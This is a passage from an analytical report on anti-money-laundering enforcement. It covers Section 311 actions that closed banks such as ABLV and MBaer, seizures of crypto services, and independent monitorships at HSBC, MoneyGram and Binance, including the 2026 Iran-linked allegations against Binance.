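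The sanctions case was legally less obvious, because a foreign exchange does not necessarily break US law by serving Iranians. Binance broke it by matching them in trades with Americans. But Lim understood this by October 2019, when he wrote that a "clean block" of US customers on the main site would minimize the risk. He wanted to persuade Zhao to adopt one.

These messages are limited evidence. The authorities chose them from a much larger collection, and Binance admitted only the facts in its plea agreement, not everything in FinCEN's order. A manager who is unsure whether a rule applies might also try to evade it. But Binance could have resolved any doubt simply by registering with FinCEN, as Binance.US did within about three months of opening.

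Legal uncertainty is a better defence to the SEC's lawsuit, which depended partly on whether particular tokens were securities, a question courts and regulators had argued over for years. Exchanges had to identify their customers whether or not the tokens were securities.

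## Institutions closed or cut off for money laundering

HSBC, TD Bank and Binance stayed in business after their settlements, but some other institutions did not. A financial firm can close over money laundering in three main ways: its supervisor withdraws its licence, the US Treasury cuts it off from dollar payments, or prosecutors seize its servers and money. These often overlap, because a bank that loses access to dollars may soon be unable to pay its depositors, and its supervisor then intervenes.

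### Losing a licence

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is the best-known example. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972. He ran it from London but registered its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no single regulator oversaw the whole group. It grew to about $20 billion in assets, with offices in some 70 countries.

In January 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money and forfeited about $15 million, but it kept operating until regulators closed it for fraud the following year. In June 1991 its auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported to the Bank of England that BCCI had hidden huge losses behind fictitious loans and unrecorded deposits. On 5 July regulators in several countries shut its offices, and the Bank of England asked a court to wind BCCI up under the Banking Act 1987.

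Britain's deposit insurance then covered 75% of the first £20,000, so a customer could claim at most £15,000. One Scottish island council had £23 million in BCCI. Liquidators recovered most of the creditors' money over about two decades. Regulators would probably have closed the bank for the fraud even if it had never handled drug money.

A small Zurich bank, MBaer Merchant Bank, lost its licence more directly because of its money-laundering controls. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA (2026), found that 98% of the assets MBaer had most recently received came from high-risk clients and that managers repeatedly overrode their own compliance department. FINMA withdrew the licence in February 2026, but MBaer appealed, and a court suspended the order. On 26 February the US Treasury proposed cutting the bank off from dollars. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation.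 The timing suggests that the American proposal led MBaer to drop the appeal, though it may have expected to lose in court anyway.

### How a Section 311 measure works

The Treasury's proposal relied on Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act. The Treasury can use this section against foreign institutions, whole countries, and types of account or transaction, but not against American banks.

FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) describes how FinCEN can find an institution to be "of primary money laundering concern". FinCEN consults the State Department and the Attorney General, and considers how much the institution helps launderers and how much legitimate business it does. It can make the finding if "reasonable grounds exist", a far lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and part of the evidence can stay secret.

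FinCEN then chooses among five special measures. Four require US banks to collect or report more information, and the fifth restricts or bans correspondent accounts. Before using the fifth, FinCEN must consult the chairman of the Federal Reserve, among others, and consider whether the action would seriously harm the international payment system. In MBaer's case, FinCEN rejected the four milder measures, partly because shell companies could make the extra information useless.

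A ban under the fifth measure requires a regulation, so FinCEN publishes a proposal and invites comments, for 30 days in MBaer's case. If FinCEN makes the rule final, US banks must close the institution's accounts and try to block its payments that arrive through other foreign banks. They must also warn any foreign bank they know to be serving the institution not to let the institution use the foreign bank's US account. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, could lose its US account if it kept passing on the institution's dollar payments.

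A proposed rule alone can destroy a bank, even though US banks can legally keep dealing with it until the rule is final. Few want to, because a small foreign bank's account earns them little, and once FinCEN has published its finding, they could hardly argue that they had no reason to suspect the payments. If they close the accounts at once, the foreign bank cannot make dollar payments even if it owns plenty of dollar assets. Its depositors hear the news and try to withdraw their money. The central bank can lend it local currency but may have few dollars to spare.

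### ABLV: thirteen days

ABLV was Latvia's third-largest bank, with about €3.7 billion in assets. On 13 February 2018 FinCEN proposed banning its correspondent accounts. It alleged that ABLV's management had made money laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices", that most of the bank's customers were high-risk shell companies registered abroad, and that the bank had bribed Latvian officials. FinCEN also linked some clients' transactions to North Korea's weapons programme. ABLV denied the allegations.

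Customers withdrew about €600 million within days. On 19 February Latvia's regulator stopped ABLV's payments at the request of the European Central Bank, which on 23 February declared the bank failing or likely to fail. ABLV's shareholders voted to liquidate it on 26 February, while FinCEN was still collecting comments. ABLV said it had raised more than €1.3 billion in liquid funds, enough to cover most of its demand deposits, so its assets may still have exceeded its debts when it failed.

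Latvia's deposit guarantee paid customers up to €100,000 each. Those with more had to wait while the liquidators checked where their money had come from.

Something similar happened to Banca Privada d'Andorra. FinCEN proposed a ban in March 2015, and the bank's Spanish subsidiary sought bankruptcy protection within a week. By the time FinCEN withdrew the proposal a year later, the Andorran authorities had taken over the bank and were dismantling it.

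### The due-process objection

An institution usually learns of FinCEN's finding at the same time as the public. It can submit comments and go to court, but its customers may have left by then.

Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, spent almost 15 years contesting its case. In September 2005 FinCEN alleged that the bank had helped North Korea launder money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. Macau's government took over its management and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Accountants hired by the Macau authorities found weak controls but no evidence that the bank had put counterfeit notes into circulation. FinCEN nevertheless made its Section 311 ban final in March 2007. Months later, as part of nuclear negotiations, the United States helped return the $25 million to North Korea. The bank sued in 2013, and FinCEN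 repealed the ban in August 2020. The bank survived with support from Macau's government, which shows that a Section 311 measure does not always close a bank.

FBME Bank held a Tanzanian licence but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014 FinCEN proposed a ban, alleging that FBME served organised criminals and a Hezbollah financier, and within days the Cypriot central bank took control of the bank's operations there. FinCEN issued a final rule a year later, and FBME sued in Washington. Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the rule in August 2015. He found that FinCEN had probably failed to share unclassified evidence that FBME needed in order to respond, and had not properly considered milder measures. Cyprus revoked the branch's licence that December. FinCEN issued a new rule in 2016, which Cooper sent back because the agency had not answered some of FBME's objections. He upheld the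 rule in April 2017, and Tanzania closed the bank the next month.

There are good reasons to act quickly under Section 311 and to keep some evidence secret, because advance warning would give criminals time to move their money and publishing all the evidence could expose informants. Neither reason explains why FinCEN withheld unclassified evidence from FBME. Defenders of Section 311 can point out that FinCEN eventually won, but making the agency correct its procedure, as Judge Cooper could, would not bring back the bank's customers.

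### Mexico and the 2025 fentanyl power

FinCEN can now act faster in cases involving opioids because it can issue an order without first publishing a proposal for comment. Congress created this power in 2024 through the FEND Off Fentanyl Act. On 25 June 2025 FinCEN issued orders against two Mexican banks, CIBanco and Intercam, and a brokerage, Vector. Milbank's *Landmark FinCEN Orders Prohibit Fund Transfers Involving Three Mexican Financial Institutions* (2025) describes these orders as the first use of the power. They are broader than a ban on correspondent accounts. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, they cover any transfer of funds to or from the three firms' Mexican entities, including transfers of cryptocurrency.

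FinCEN published a summary of its evidence against each firm:

| Firm | Approximate size | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| CIBanco | $7 billion in assets | An employee helped open an account to launder $10 million for a Gulf Cartel member; $2.1 million in payments to Chinese suppliers of fentanyl ingredients |
| Intercam | $4 billion in assets | Executives discussed laundering schemes with suspected members of the Jalisco cartel; $1.5 million in payments to Chinese suppliers |
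| Vector | $11 billion under management | A Sinaloa cartel courier laundered $2 million; $1 million in payments to Chinese suppliers |

All three denied wrongdoing, and President Claudia Sheinbaum said the United States had supplied no proof. The alleged sums are small, and CIBanco's come to little more than 1% of the drug money investigators traced through HSBC. But FinCEN may have had other evidence it could not publish, and an executive who plans laundering schemes with a cartel is a serious problem whatever the amount.

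Mexico's banking regulator took temporary control of the firms within two days. The U.S. Department of the Treasury postponed the ban to 4 September and then to 20 October 2025, which gave customers time to leave. Business partners started leaving before the ban took effect, and Visa cut off foreign transactions on CIBanco's cards.

Kapital, another Mexican bank, took over Intercam's business, and the brokerage Finamex took on Vector's clients. CIBanco sold its large trust business and gave up its banking licence in October. Mexico's deposit insurer then repaid CIBanco's remaining depositors up to about 3.4 million pesos, roughly $185,000. Most customers of the three firms therefore kept their money, although the firms were gone or much reduced within four months.

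### Seized digital services

Prosecutors usually have to rely on seizure when a digital-currency service has no serious supervisor. Liberty Reserve, based in Costa Rica, let customers send each other digital dollars and did not verify their identities. An undercover agent opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "Completely Made Up City". In May 2013 US prosecutors seized its website and charged its founder, Arthur Budovsky. FinCEN made a Section 311 finding against it the same day. Prosecutors said it had laundered more than $6 billion. Budovsky received a 20-year prison sentence. Many criminal users moved to Perfect Money, a similar service, or to bitcoin.

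US authorities seized the website of the Russian-run exchange BTC-e in July 2017, and Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, one of its operators. Within two months, a successor called WEX opened with BTC-e's customer accounts. It gave customers part of their balances in the original currencies and the rest in tokens that it promised to redeem. WEX stopped paying withdrawals in 2018, so many of the same customers lost money again. Vinnik pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 but returned to Russia in a prisoner swap in February 2025.

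Garantex, the Russian exchange that had also used Binance, kept operating for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and websites and froze more than $26 million. Indian police arrested one of its administrators, Aleksej Besciokov, a few days later. Customers soon recovered balances through a new exchange, Grinex. OFAC sanctioned Grinex that August, saying that Garantex employees had created it as a successor.

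A seizure can shut a service overnight, but its users can move elsewhere, and its operators may be able to reopen under a new name if they stay in a country that won't arrest them.

### The large bank sanctioned in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would sanction a large bank the following Monday. On 14 September OFAC announced sanctions on VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, in *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026).

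The Treasury accused VTB of opening offices in Iran, setting up correspondent relationships with sanctioned Iranian banks and trying to move billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. OFAC acted under an executive order on sanctions, not Section 311, according to Al-Monitor's *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (2026). The order freezes VTB's property under American control and exposes foreign banks that deal with VTB to US penalties, known as secondary sanctions.

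VTB had little dollar business left to lose. The United States had already sanctioned it in February 2022 over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* noted. The main new effect was the greater risk to banks in other countries that still worked with it.

The action was part of Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to isolate Iran that also produced two new Section 311 proposals. On 28 August FinCEN proposed cutting off the United Arab Emirates (UAE) branches of Egypt's Banque Misr, alleging that 103 Iranian front companies had moved $1.8 billion through them, according to Pape (2026), in *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*. On 2 December FinCEN proposed the same for the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited, over hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions, according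 to Lawder, Shahid and Maccioni (2026), in *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*.

Neither proposal caused an immediate collapse. Two days after the first proposal, the Egyptian and UAE central banks said Banque Misr's branches were operating as usual, and the UAE central bank gave a similar assurance about United Bank, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank says all branches of Pakistan's United Bank to continue* (2026). Regulators have a reason to calm depositors, so these statements are weak evidence about the branches' health. But both branch networks belong to large banks, while ABLV had no parent to support it.

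### Who closes and who pays

Most of the institutions that closed were small and foreign. The big banks generally paid and carried on.

| Institution | Home | Approximate size | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| MBaer | Switzerland | $6 billion in client assets | Liquidated |
| ABLV | Latvia | $4.6 billion in assets | Liquidated |
| CIBanco | Mexico | $7 billion in assets | Liquidated |
| BCCI | Luxembourg and Cayman Islands | $20 billion in assets | Liquidated |
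| TD's US banks | United States, Canadian parent | $434 billion in assets | Convicted, fined and capped |
| Danske Bank | Denmark | over $500 billion in assets | Convicted and fined |
| HSBC | United Kingdom | $2.7 trillion in assets | Paid under a deferred prosecution agreement |

Concern about financial stability explains part of this. Officials feared the effects of closing HSBC, and Section 311 requires FinCEN to consider harm to the payment system. FinCEN noted that MBaer was not systemically important and had fewer than five correspondent accounts at US institutions, a finding it could not have made about HSBC.

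The law also requires hearings before a US bank can lose its charter, but a foreign bank can lose its dollar accounts because of a proposed action.

Small banks may also be more deeply involved in crime. A large bank with poor controls still serves millions of ordinary customers, whereas FinCEN described ABLV and MBaer as businesses built around risky clients. But Danske's Estonian branch served much the same kind of customers as ABLV on a far larger scale, and Danske survived. The branch was a small part of a large bank, so cutting off the whole group would have punished many people in Denmark who had nothing to do with the branch.

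Diplomacy can also affect which banks are named. When Bessent announced measures against Iran's trading partners in August 2026, he did not name the Chinese banks that help process Iranian payments. Semafor's *Bessent expands threat of secondary sanctions on Iran* noted that naming them would have upset relations shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Bessent called the idea that Washington was reluctant to penalise major trading partners "a completely false narrative" (Hussein, 2026, *U.S. plans to sanction another bank in effort to clamp down*). The United States has cut off Chinese banks before, including Bank of Kunlun in 2012 and Bank of Dandong in 2017, but both were small by Chinese standards.

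Turkey offers a similar contrast. On 4 September 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Golden Global, an Istanbul investment bank with assets of about $517 million. The much larger state-run Halkbank, which US prosecutors had charged with helping Iran evade sanctions, had announced a settlement with the Justice Department the day before, PBS reported.

VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, is the main exception to the pattern of large banks escaping being cut off. The United States sanctioned it in 2022 to damage the Russian economy, the kind of harm officials had tried to avoid in HSBC's case. Size therefore protects a bank mainly when the United States wants to keep the financial system of the bank's home country stable.

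## Independent monitors at HSBC, MoneyGram and Binance

Large firms that settle money-laundering cases and stay in business often have to let an independent monitor check for several years whether they are fixing their controls. HSBC and the money-transfer company MoneyGram accepted monitors in 2012, and Binance has had two since 2024. But MoneyGram broke its settlement agreement while it had a monitor, and HSBC's monitor repeatedly doubted the bank's progress. Binance faces allegations about large Iran-linked transfers, mostly made after its monitors started work.

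### How a monitorship works

Prosecutors once faced few restrictions in choosing monitors. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general who had been his boss, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. The work was worth $28 million to $52 million over about 18 months. After an outcry, the Justice Department adopted rules in 2008 that guard against conflicts of interest and require a committee to consider the candidates.

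FinCEN's 2023 order against Binance required the company to give FinCEN a ranked list of candidates for monitor. FinCEN could advertise the job itself if it thought Binance was proposing people in bad faith. Candidates had to certify that they had not worked for Binance in the previous two years and had no financial interest in it. Binance pays the monitor, but cannot hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for other work until two years after the monitorship ends.

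Binance must give the monitor access to relevant documents, offices and employees, and must try to arrange interviews with former staff. It can withhold material that is legally privileged or that it reasonably believes it cannot lawfully share. If Binance and the monitor can't agree on what may be withheld, Binance must explain its legal grounds to FinCEN, which can try to compel access. This exception could matter a good deal because Binance has customers in many countries with different data-protection laws.

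The monitor concentrates on the riskiest parts of Binance's business and does not check everything. The order suggests looking at whether identity checks cover sub-accounts, how staff handle alerts, whether the compliance department has enough people, and whether Binance can spot users on virtual private networks. The monitor can watch systems in use, run tests, and rely on Binance's own audits if they seem sound. An important omission is that the monitor assesses only whether Binance files its overdue suspicious transaction reports for 2018 to 2022, not whether it reports new suspicious transactions to FinCEN.

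The monitor writes at least five reports over five years. In the first, the monitor sets the scope of the work. In the second, the monitor assesses Binance's plan for fixing problems, and in the next two tests whether the fixes were made and still work. In the last, the monitor decides whether to certify that Binance's AML programme is reasonably designed and implemented.

Binance normally has 180 days to carry out the monitor's recommendations. If it objects to one as impractical or too expensive, it can propose an alternative. If Binance and the monitor still disagree, Binance does not have to act on the recommendation until FinCEN has considered the dispute. The monitor can therefore advise and report, but cannot give the company orders.

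If the monitor suspects that someone at Binance broke the law, it usually tells Binance's general counsel and chief compliance officer first. When the suspicion involves senior managers or obstruction of justice, the monitor should generally go straight to FinCEN. It must also tell FinCEN immediately about misconduct that appears to be an actual violation, and about information that Binance withholds without good cause. FinCEN decides whether any of these reports leads to a penalty.

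### HSBC: three years of doubts

HSBC's monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor who ran the compliance firm Exiger. He began work in July 2013 and also reported to the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. His first annual follow-up report, finished in January 2015, was about 1,000 pages long and included reviews of HSBC's business in individual countries.

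Outsiders know his main conclusions only from a summary that prosecutors filed in court in April 2015 and from HSBC's annual reports. According to the summary, HSBC was making progress, but too slowly in two important areas, corporate culture and compliance technology. Senior managers in its American investment banking business had also pushed back against critical findings by the bank's internal auditors.

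In early 2016 HSBC told investors that Cherkasky had again found progress but had significant concerns about its pace, weaknesses in systems and controls, and instances of potential financial crime. He doubted that HSBC was on track to build an effective and lasting programme within the agreement's five years. Pending further review, he did not certify that the bank was carrying out the required reforms. A year later HSBC reported that Cherkasky had credited it with better global AML policies but had repeated his concerns and again had not certified the reforms.

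Prosecutors let the agreement expire that December, about ten months after the third report. HSBC may have improved enough in the meantime to satisfy them, but they did not publish an explanation addressing the monitor's doubts. Cherkasky continued to work for the British and American bank regulators for a time. His worries about technology seem to have been justified, because the British regulator's 2021 fine covered faulty transaction monitoring up to March 2018.

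The conclusions HSBC disclosed suggest that Cherkasky was not too lenient with the bank, although critics often argue that monitors will be because they depend on companies for fees. The weakness at HSBC was in the response to his criticism. He twice declined to certify the bank's reforms, and prosecutors did not publicly declare a breach or extend the agreement either time.

### Why the HSBC report stayed sealed

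Hubert Dean Moore Jr., an HSBC mortgage customer from Pennsylvania with a complaint against the bank, asked to see the 2015 report. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version, reasoning that the public had a right to see a document he was using to supervise the case.

HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that bank employees would be less candid with a monitor if their words might become public, and that criminals could use the report to find weak points. Foreign regulators had also shared information on the understanding that it would stay confidential.

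The appeals court ruled in 2017 that the report was not a "judicial document". The public's right of access covers documents that help a court do its job, and Gleeson had no authority to supervise the agreement. The court therefore did not have to decide how much harm publication would cause. One of the judges, Rosemary Pooler, agreed with the result but urged Congress to consider giving courts a role in reviewing such agreements.

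The journalist Jason Leopold instead requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. A lower court allowed the Justice Department to withhold the whole report under an exemption for bank examinations. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington sent the case back because the department also had to show that disclosure would foreseeably cause harm.

Some of the arguments for secrecy are strong, since a current list of the payments a bank fails to screen could help a money launderer. The arguments are weaker for an old report on software the bank has since replaced, and they hardly apply to a short statement of whether the monitor certified the programme.

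### MoneyGram: a breach under supervision

MoneyGram sends money between customers through shops and other agents. In November 2012 it admitted aiding wire fraud and failing to maintain an effective AML programme. Swindlers had persuaded victims, many of them elderly, to send money to claim invented prizes or help relatives supposedly in trouble, and some MoneyGram agents took part in the schemes. MoneyGram forfeited $100 million and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement that required a monitor for five years.

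Prosecutors extended the agreement several times after it was due to end in November 2017. A year later they announced that MoneyGram had broken it. The company's system for blocking known fraudsters had malfunctioned, and between April 2015 and October 2016 MoneyGram processed at least $125 million in additional fraudulent transfers. The company had not properly disclosed the weaknesses to the government or completed all the improvements it had promised.

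MoneyGram agreed to forfeit another $125 million and to extend the agreement by 30 months. The new terms required it to ask for government identification from everyone who sent or received money, anywhere in the world, and to block people within two days of a victim reporting them. The settlement also resolved a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that MoneyGram had violated a 2009 order on fraud. Prosecutors had the criminal charges dismissed in 2021.

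MoneyGram's second forfeiture equaled the minimum amount of additional fraud. It could help compensate victims, but it was a mild punishment for breaking an agreement with the Justice Department, and the company still avoided a conviction.

The monitor was in place for all 18 months that the system malfunctioned. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not credit the monitor with discovering the fault, so the case is not good evidence that monitors catch such failures quickly. But because prosecutors already had a signed agreement with detailed promises and suspended charges, they could demand money, stricter rules and more time without building an entirely new case. They could not have done this if MoneyGram had simply paid a fine in 2012.

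### Binance's two monitors

The Justice Department and FinCEN chose different monitors for Binance. The Wall Street Journal reported the choices in May 2024, according to a letter from Democratic members of Congress Casten and Meeks (2026) and eight colleagues. The expected end dates below assume that both monitors started around then.

| | Justice Department | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Frances McLeod of Forensic Risk Alliance, a consulting firm | Sharon Cohen Levin of Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm |
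| Length | Three years | Five years |
| Expected end | About May 2027 | About May 2029 |

Binance presented itself as a reformed company. In November 2024 it planned to employ 645 full-time compliance staff by the end of the year, up 34%. But in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Binance had urged the Trump administration to end the monitorships or reduce their length and scope. A Binance spokesperson said the company was "fine-tuning the rules" but not loosening its controls.

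The political climate had become more favourable to such a request. In March 2025 a judge let the Justice Department end the monitorship of the mining company Glencore early, and the department later dropped a requirement for the aircraft maker Boeing to have an independent monitor, according to Weiss (2026), *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*. In May 2025 the department adopted a policy of using monitors more sparingly. That September prosecutors were discussing a deal that would let Binance drop the department's monitor, according to anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). No deal had become public by early December 2026.

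### The dismissed investigators

The most serious allegations about Binance's conduct since its plea came from its own compliance staff. *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2026) reports that internal investigators found that entities tied to Iran had received more than $1 billion through the exchange between March 2024 and August 2025. The money moved in Tether, a token whose value follows the dollar. Binance dismissed at least five of the investigators, starting in late 2025. Some had led its work on sanctions evasion and terrorist financing, and at least three had come from law enforcement.

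The reporters relied on internal documents and anonymous sources, and could not establish why the investigators lost their jobs. Binance denied dismissing anyone for reporting possible sanctions violations. It said that an internal review, conducted with legal advice, had found no evidence that it broke sanctions law.

The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published more detail on 23 February 2026, summarised in The Block's *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran* (2026). The Times put the total at about $1.7 billion and reported that users had logged in to more than 1,500 Binance accounts from Iran. Much of the attention fell on two Hong Kong companies, Blessed Trust, which handled ordinary currency for Binance, and Hexa Whale Trading. The Journal reported that Hexa Whale moved about $500 million to the Iranian network. These totals probably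 overlap with the earlier figure of more than $1 billion, so they should not be added to it.

A director of Blessed Trust told the Times that his company had not knowingly broken sanctions or paid Iranian entities. Binance again rejected the reports. It said it had detected and reported the suspicious activity, and that this showed its controls were working. It also said its direct dealings with the four largest Iranian exchanges had fallen from $4.19 million in January 2024 to $0.11 million two years later.

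Binance's first point is partly persuasive. If the reports are right, its own staff found the transfers, which could hardly have happened when the exchange let people trade with only an email address. But good detection is of limited use if managers then ignore or punish the staff responsible for it. The figures for the four exchanges do not address the main allegation, that money reached Iran through intermediaries.

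The reasons for the dismissals remain in dispute. The Times reported that Binance had disciplined at least four investigators, soon after they reported the Iran-linked transfers, for allegedly mishandling confidential client data. The company cited "unauthorized disclosure". Both accounts could be true, since an investigator could uncover a real problem and also break a rule on client data. The FinCEN order forbids Binance to retaliate against the monitor, but for Binance's own employees it only requires a consultant to review whether the company protects people who report violations.

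Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an inquiry on 24 February. Binance replied in March that it had removed Hexa Whale in August 2025 and Blessed Trust in January 2026, after hearing from law enforcement, and that its platform had sent no money directly to sanctioned entities, according to *Binance Tells Senate Panel It Found No Direct Iran Transactions*. In an April letter for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Blumenthal calculated from Binance's dates that it had taken two months to answer law enforcement's requests about Hexa Whale and another two to remove it, and that it had removed Blessed Trust at least five months after a warning. He also cited a press report that Binance had labelled some suspect accounts with an instruction not to block them. Binance had not handed over the records he requested.

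A letter from four senators (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report from May that Binance executives had let Babak Zanjani, an Iranian businessman, carry out more than $850 million in transactions over two years despite internal warnings. Most of that period came before the United States added Zanjani to its sanctions list in January 2026. Binance had disputed earlier press accounts of its links with Iran.

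### What the monitors knew

The dismissed investigators examined an 18-month period, nearly all of which came after the monitors were appointed. Neither monitor has said publicly when she learned of the transfers. McLeod and Levin did not respond when Weiss asked for comment in April 2026.

Casten and Meeks cited press reports that FinCEN's monitor, Sullivan & Cromwell, had requested information about the Iran-linked transactions, including Blessed Trust's account, and that Binance had blocked many of the firm's earlier requests. The order required Levin to tell FinCEN about any refusal she considered unjustified. If the reports are correct, the monitor could have followed every rule, and FinCEN could have known about the problem for months, without the public hearing about it.

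Blumenthal (2026) asked FinCEN in April whether the monitor had faced obstruction or reported any misconduct, and whether anyone had discussed ending her work early. In June the four senators wrote that the Justice Department and the Treasury had failed to respond meaningfully to recent questions from Congress, and asked whether the monitors were still in place. The letters show how little members of Congress could learn about the monitorships, but they are not independent evidence against Binance, because Democrats wrote all of them and the allegations come mainly from newspapers.

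In a private letter, a Treasury under secretary reminded Binance that it must cooperate fully with the monitoring programme and hand over important records on time, according to Unchained's *Treasury privately demands Binance comply with 2023 monitoring program*, which summarised a report by The Information. The letter became public on 7 May 2026, a few weeks after it was sent. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026) reported that the Treasury had also asked for employee interviews and records to investigate possible sanctions violations. Binance replied that it was committed to cooperating with the monitor and welcomed the Treasury's feedback. The letter suggests that officials thought Binance's cooperation had fallen short, though they have not made a formal finding.

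### The Justice Department's review

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department was investigating Iran's use of Binance. It was unclear whether prosecutors suspected the exchange itself or only its users.

In September the Justice Department said that companies had used Binance to move $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That month federal prosecutors in Manhattan applied to forfeit $61 million from Binance. They alleged that the money came from black-market sales of Iranian oil and that its owners had laundered it through the exchange. This kind of forfeiture case concerns the source of the money and does not accuse the exchange of a crime.

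The Manhattan office is also examining whether Binance broke sanctions law by failing to stop certain transactions. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) reported that on 9 October Tysen Duva, head of the department's Criminal Division, confirmed to Bloomberg that prosecutors were still investigating and were reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement. Duva gave no details and did not say that Binance had breached the settlement. Prosecutors had not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the inquiry could end without charges. Binance said it was continuing to strengthen its controls and would cooperate.

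The plea gives prosecutors some leverage in this inquiry. Binance must cooperate fully with government investigations into other conduct while the agreement lasts, according to the terms the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) summarised for the court. Refusing to hand over evidence could therefore breach the agreement even if the Iran-linked transfers turned out to be lawful.

On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported that Binance had delayed firing an executive who oversaw part of its Latin American business. According to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026), he had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected drug trafficking, and sent smaller sums to accounts that federal agents were investigating. Company records indicated that Binance knew about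 some of the transactions before it fired him. The company eventually referred its findings to the Justice Department. Its internal inquiry did not establish why he made the transfers, and the Times found no evidence that he had been charged.

Both monitorships appear to still be in force. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) described the exchange in late September as still under a court-ordered monitor, presumably the Justice Department's. The Treasury's letter in the spring implies that FinCEN's monitor was working then, and neither agency had announced an early end to its monitorship by early December.

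### Who pays, and how much

Monitors can be expensive. In 2013 a court appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after finding that the company had conspired to fix e-book prices. He charged $1,100 an hour, and Apple complained about a bill of more than $138,000 for his first two weeks. Neither HSBC nor Binance has published the full cost of its monitors. For firms of their size the fees are probably small next to the penalties, but employees also have to spend time finding documents and giving interviews.

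The monitored company pays the monitor, which creates a more serious problem. A monitor has to satisfy the government, but one known for being strict may be left off the next company's list of candidates. New York's financial regulator found that consultants in similar positions had yielded to banks. In 2014 it made a PricewaterhouseCoopers unit pay $25 million for weakening a report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ's sanctions violations. The consultants had removed a warning from the report at the bank's request.

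An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who selects and pays auditors can improve audits. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on a trial of pollution audits at 473 industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

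The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a bank's controls. FinCEN's rules already deal with part of the problem by giving the agency the final choice of monitor and barring the monitor from later work for the client. They do not provide for a central fund or routine rechecking by a second team, both of which an industry levy could finance.

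### Do monitors change firms?

Nobody has run a similar experiment on corporate monitors, and ordinary comparisons between firms with and without them are unreliable. Prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the firms they trust least. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found that only about a quarter of federal agreements with companies between 2001 and 2012 required one. If monitored firms reoffended more often, they might have been worse to begin with. A good monitor is also likely to find violations that would otherwise stay hidden, which could make a firm's record look worse.

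The government has done little to fill this gap. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its deferred and non-prosecution agreements worked. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor who studies monitors, proposed in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2023 making the outcomes of monitorships public. Even brief reports would let researchers compare how many firms completed their reforms, needed more time or broke the law again.

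Monitors have sometimes found faults that others missed. Standard Chartered, a British bank, accepted a monitor in 2012 as part of a settlement with New York's regulator over Iranian payments. The monitor tested the bank's transaction monitoring software, which a fine would not have led anyone to do, and found that it had failed to flag large numbers of risky payments, many of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. In August 2014 the regulator fined the bank another $300 million, restricted some of its dollar business and extended the monitor's term by two years.

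In that case the regulator acted quickly and publicly on what the monitor found. HSBC's monitor seems to have been just as critical, but his findings went to prosecutors who could keep them secret. The prosecutors had to either accept slow progress or revive a case they had been afraid to bring in 2012.

The argument for a monitor is probably strongest at Binance. Bank examiners in several countries already oversaw HSBC and could have done much of the monitor's work. No American agency routinely examines Binance.com, which is supposed to have left the United States. Without the monitors, US authorities would have to rely mainly on blockchain records, informants and what the company tells them.

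## Who was punished personally

Shareholders pay for a corporate fine, and a monitor examines a company's systems but does not punish anyone. Changpeng Zhao of Binance, sentenced to four months, is the only chief executive US judges have sent to prison over the failures at HSBC, TD Bank and Binance. Judges have also jailed junior TD employees, one of them for 46 months. By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against any senior executive of HSBC or TD.

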